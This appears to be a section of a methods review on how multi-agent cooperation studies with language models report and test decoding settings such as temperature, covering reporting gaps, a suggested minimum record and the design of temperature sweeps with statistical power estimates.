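Experimenters who cannot set the temperature can still make short moves less random by sending each request twice, independently, and using the answer only if both replies choose the same move. If the replies differ, they send both requests again. This method selects a move of probability p in proportion to p², which is the temperature rule at T = 0.5 relative to the model's existing setting. An agent that takes 10 tons 90% of the time and 15 tons otherwise would then take 10 tons 98.8% of the time. If the agent reasons before it chooses, the method sharpens the overall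 probabilities of its moves but leaves the randomness of its reasoning unchanged, so the result can differ from that of lowering the temperature.

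## What cooperation studies report about decoding, and what a reader needs

Readers can allow for an unusual temperature only if the study states it. Many cooperation studies give their temperature, and neither of the two relevant reviews shows that such studies rarely report their decoding settings. Readers have more trouble finding out how often replies were unreadable and what the software did with them.

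### What the two reviews counted

ODD is a standard template for describing simulations of interacting agents. Downes and colleagues extended it to cover prompts, model settings and parsing, and reviewed 28 simulations published between 2023 and 2026 to show why the extension was needed. They scored each item 2 if an independent programmer could determine it from the paper, its supplement, or linked material such as code; 1 if the paper named it but left something important open; and 0 if the programmer would have to guess.

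General features of the simulations, such as their schedule and the agents' characters, averaged 1.52, while inference configuration averaged only 0.48. Inference configuration covers six items: the model's version, its build identifier, the provider and access date, the decoding parameters, the numerical precision and any extra training. Downes and colleagues report a separate score for the build identifier, which was zero in all 28 papers, but not for the decoding parameters.

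The average score of 0.48 is a poor measure of how fully the papers report decoding settings. The 28 papers used models in 43 roles, such as agent or judge, and the average rests on 186 scores, or about 4.3 per role. A typical role therefore received about 2.1 points in total. Those points could come almost entirely from complete decoding settings, or entirely from the model's version and provider, with no decoding settings reported. Including the build identifier also lowers the average, which would be about 0.62 without it. Authors can't always report this identifier because some services, such as Amazon's Bedrock, don't disclose it.

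The review's best-known finding, that no paper fully specifies its main model call, rests on 12 items that don't include temperature or any other decoding setting. Seven cover how the software builds the prompt, and five cover how it turns the reply into a move. No paper scored 2 on all 12 items, and 77% of the scores were below 2.

Two of those items, the retry policy and the share of replies the software could not read, matter a great deal at high temperatures. Of the 27 papers scored on each item, 23 got zero for the first and 25 got zero for the second. Because fallback actions can raise or lower measured cooperation, readers of most of these papers cannot tell whether unreadable replies affected the result. One person did all the scoring with a new instrument, and Downes and colleagues call the 77% figure indicative.

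*Position* (2025) gives more direct evidence on temperature. In it, Anthis, Liu and colleagues argue that language models are a promising way to simulate human research subjects, and they list 53 papers that compared models with human data. Three of the studies they reviewed used different temperatures, and "only a few other" studies mentioned temperature. They don't give the exact number, but most of the papers evidently did not discuss temperature.

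Most of the 53 papers simulated surveys or single decisions, so this finding may not carry over to repeated games. The review also covered broader problems, such as bias and a lack of diversity in the answers, and it could have missed a temperature reported only in an appendix or in the code.

### Settings in ten cooperation studies

Three cooperation studies differ widely in how they report decoding settings. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had seven agents contribute to a shared pool and choose each round whether to join a group that could punish and reward its members. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared ordinary and reasoning models in six economic games and had groups of four play one of the games repeatedly. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues,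 2023) had GPT models play two-player games with each other.

| Study | Temperature | Truncation rule | Rounds | Where the setting appears | What the robustness checks varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | 1.0 for four ordinary models, none listed for reasoning models | none listed | 15 | appendix | game rules, prompt wording |
| Li and Shirado | "default", no value | "default", no value | 10 | methods section | model family, starting points |
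| Akata and colleagues | 0 | default, no value | 10 | main text | order and names of the options, units of the payoffs |

Little is missing from the entry for Akata and colleagues, although it looks incomplete. They used greedy decoding, so a truncation rule would change nothing. They also limited each answer to one token, which rules out loops within a reply. Of the 28 papers that Downes and colleagues reviewed, this one scored highest for describing its main model call.

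In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner had defected once. Stray defections do the most damage between players this unforgiving, but they hardly ever happen at temperature 0, the experiment's setting. The results therefore don't show how long two such players would cooperate if they sampled their moves at a higher temperature.

A reader has to guess the temperature used in Li and Shirado's study. Anthis and colleagues note that most services use a default of 1, but Li and Shirado reached their models through four services, so the guess has to be right for each. They also used GPT-4o to interpret replies more complex than a bare choice, without giving settings for that step. Yet the paper scores 1.29 for describing its main call, well above the review's average of 0.90, so studies that report prompts carefully don't always do the same for decoding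 settings.

The missing temperature value weakens some of their findings more than others. In a single-round game, GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it had to reason in 15 steps first. If both conditions used the same default temperature, temperature alone can't explain the drop, although a different setting might have made the drop larger or smaller. The comparison between GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 is less reliable because their defaults may differ.

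Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues explain that the reasoning models use their own internal parameters, so their comparison of ordinary and reasoning models may also compare two ways of decoding. Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.7 out of 20 tokens and o1-mini contributed 5.4, a gap too wide to dismiss for that reason.

Seven cooperation studies from earlier sections also state a temperature:

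| Study | Temperatures | Rounds in a run |
|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues | 0 | up to 12 |
| Shen and colleagues | 0.8 | up to 12 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.7 | up to 500 |
| Huynh and colleagues | 0.7, with a repeat at 0 | 10 |
| Fontana and colleagues | 0.7, with repeats at 0.1 and 1 | 100 |
| Borah | 0, with repeats at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 | up to 12 |
| Wu and colleagues, pricing game | 0, 0.7 and 1.2 | up to 1,200 |

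These ten studies are a hand-picked sample, so they can't show how common any reporting practice is. A reader looking for evidence about temperature will mostly find studies that mention it without comparing different values. In this sample, only the pricing-game study compared temperatures in long games where agents could respond to one another.

Where a paper reports its settings can also matter. The original naming game study used a temperature of 0.5 and top-k of 10, and listed both in a supplementary table. Downes and colleagues rebuilt the game with a different model, a temperature of 0.7 and top-k of 40. They describe the original values as easy to miss, and cite their own use of different values as an example of the problem.

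### Why authors leave settings out

The use of defaults has the most direct support as an explanation for unreported temperatures. A researcher who never sets the temperature has no number to copy into the paper. Li and Shirado's reference to "default" settings fits this explanation and shows that some researchers do rely on defaults, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

Researchers may also regard one value as neutral. Anthis and colleagues describe a study in which researchers argued that a temperature of 1 reflects the model's own probabilities, so the setting has no meaningful bearing on comparisons with people. This is some evidence that researchers see 1 as neutral. The idea that they also see 0 as neutral is conjecture. It is a poor explanation for why papers omit the temperature, since Piatti, Akata, Borah and their colleagues all report using 0, but it might explain why researchers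 don't feel they have to justify that choice.

Short games could also lead researchers to omit decoding settings from their papers. A team that sees no difference between two temperatures over ten rounds may decide that temperature isn't worth reporting, though there is no evidence that this has happened.

Simulations that use several models have more settings to report, and Downes and colleagues found that authors documented secondary models less well. The average score for inference configuration was 0.53 for agents alone and 0.48 for all roles, which implies about 0.39 for the other roles if every role had the same number of scores. But even if authors had documented the other roles as well as the agents, the overall average would have been only 0.53, so secondary models explain little of the poor documentation.

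Another explanation, which Downes and colleagues favour, is that authors have no standard place to put this information. In their review, items covered by existing templates averaged 1.68, while items without a customary place averaged 0.69. This large difference could have other causes. For example, social scientists may find an agent's character more interesting to describe than its retry policy. A better test would compare papers from before and after their authors adopted a template. Downes and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown that their own template helps.

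Cost better explains why studies don't test different decoding settings than why they don't report the ones they used. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran most models five times but the two most expensive only once, which they attribute to their budget. A limited budget would also discourage a temperature sweep, which multiplies the number of runs.

### A minimum record

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) says that researchers must report the exact model version, the dates of the study and every parameter they set that affects the output. They should also report the values they left at their defaults, because providers can change defaults. The guidelines cover studies that use models as simulated participants, so they suit agent simulations fairly well.

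Baltes and colleagues also warn that temperature 0 can make text repetitive and does not guarantee identical output. Authors who choose it mainly for reproducibility should say so and acknowledge its possible effect on quality. This would help readers of a long simulation, because a team that wanted repeatable runs may have increased the risk of loops without considering it.

Publishing the code is useful but cannot replace a written record. Baltes and colleagues cite a study of software-engineering papers, 18 of which used OpenAI models and supplied their materials. Only five of the 18 supplied enough to run, and none of those five could be fully reproduced.

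The table below combines this advice with the items from Downes and colleagues and adds details that earlier sections showed to be important. Its entries describe an invented fishery study.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model | exact version, provider, precision if known, dates of the first and last run |
| Temperature | 0.7, with a test showing that the setting takes effect |
| Reason for the temperature | same value as the study we are repeating |
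| Truncation | top-p 0.95, after temperature; top-k and min-p off |
| Penalties | none |
| Reasoning effort and reply limit | medium; 1,024 tokens |
| History | last ten months, newest first |
| Parser | takes the number on the reply's final line |
| Retries and fallback | up to three retries with the same prompt, then a catch of 0 tons |
| Unreadable replies | 0.4% of first attempts, with a count for each month |
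| Other model calls | monthly summaries by the same model at temperature 0 |

Most of these entries already exist in the software's configuration, so recording them takes little extra work. The exception is the count of unreadable replies, because the software has to log each failure as it happens. In the naming game run by Downes and colleagues, the software repeated a failed request up to three times and then picked a letter at random. They report 127 failures in about 32,000 calls, which shows that the fallback rule hardly mattered.

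Authors cannot close every gap. Some services provide a fingerprint that identifies the system behind a reply, but Baltes and colleagues point out that it can only be used to detect a change, not to restore the earlier system.

### A temperature sweep for a long run

Even a complete record doesn't show what would have happened at another temperature. United Nations University offers a simulation builder that can repeat a run many times while varying the temperature. Choosing what to compare and what to count is harder than finding software to run the tests.

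A reasonable sweep for a 300-round game would use temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7, 1 and 1.3. The studies above commonly use 0, 0.7 and 1. Adding 0.4 would show how quickly loops fade as the temperature rises, and 1.3 is high enough to have damaged the text of the more fragile models that La Rosa tested. The sweep would keep one truncation rule throughout, then repeat the highest temperature with a stricter one. If cooperation falls at 1.3 and the stricter rule restores it, stray tokens probably caused the drop. If the stricter rule doesn't restore it, greater variety among sensible choices may be responsible.

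Agents' names and speaking order can make runs diverge even at temperature 0, so the team should prepare 20 starting setups and use the same 20 at every temperature. It should also alternate between temperatures, in case the provider changes the model partway through.

In every round, the software should record:

- the share of replies that loop, using a fixed test such as the 30-token rule of Pipis and colleagues
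- the share of messages that copy one from an earlier round
- the share of first attempts that the parser cannot read
- the share of moves that are fallback actions
- the cooperation rate

An average over a whole run can hide a breakdown that starts late. Suppose agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate in 80% of their readable replies throughout a 300-round run. All replies are readable for the first 200 rounds. In the last 100, 40% are unreadable and the software records them as defections, so measured cooperation falls to 48%. The average for the run is 69%, and a reader who saw only that number might conclude that the temperature had made the agents a little more selfish.

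Reporting cooperation with and without degenerate rounds would expose the problem. The team has to define these rounds in advance, for example as rounds in which any reply loops or is unreadable. Excluding them does not undo their effect on later rounds, because the false defections are already in the history and may have provoked real ones. It is therefore useful to also report cooperation before the first degenerate round, when no such reactions can have occurred. This figure covers fewer rounds in runs that break down early, so the team should report how many rounds each figure includes.

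The number of runs matters just as much. Suppose a team runs five simulations at a low temperature, where the shared resource never collapses, and five at a higher temperature, where it sometimes does. By a standard test for small samples (Fisher's exact test, two-sided, at the 5% level), the difference is significant only if at least four of the five higher-temperature runs collapse. If the true risk of collapse at the higher temperature is 50% per run, the test will miss the difference about 81% of the time.

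| Runs at each temperature | Collapses needed at the higher one | Chance of detecting a 10% risk | Chance of detecting a 20% risk | Chance of detecting a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 19% |
| 20 | 5 | 4% | 37% | 99% |
| 50 | 6 | 38% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 6 | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Even 20 runs leave a lot of uncertainty. Downes and colleagues report that 35% of baseline runs in the naming game settled on the letter M, with a 95% confidence interval from 18% to 57%. Only one of their seven variants differed clearly from the baseline. Comparing five temperatures also involves ten possible pairs, so the team should name its main comparison before it starts.

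Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reported that, in early 2025, a run with seven agents and 15 rounds cost $0.19 with GPT-4o-mini and $7.16 with GPT-4o. If the cost rises in proportion to the number of rounds, 100 runs of 300 rounds would cost about $380 with the smaller model and $14,300 with the larger one. Longer histories in the prompts would raise these costs.

When money is short, longer runs can be more useful than more runs. Suppose the higher temperature creates a 2% risk of collapse in each round. Five runs of 12 rounds at each setting would detect this effect about 1% of the time, compared with about 87% for five runs of 100 rounds, because most of the high-temperature runs would have collapsed by then. Longer runs help detect failures that accumulate and end a run, as long as the risk stays roughly constant. They help much less with detecting a small change in the average cooperation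 rate, because rounds from the same run are not independent.
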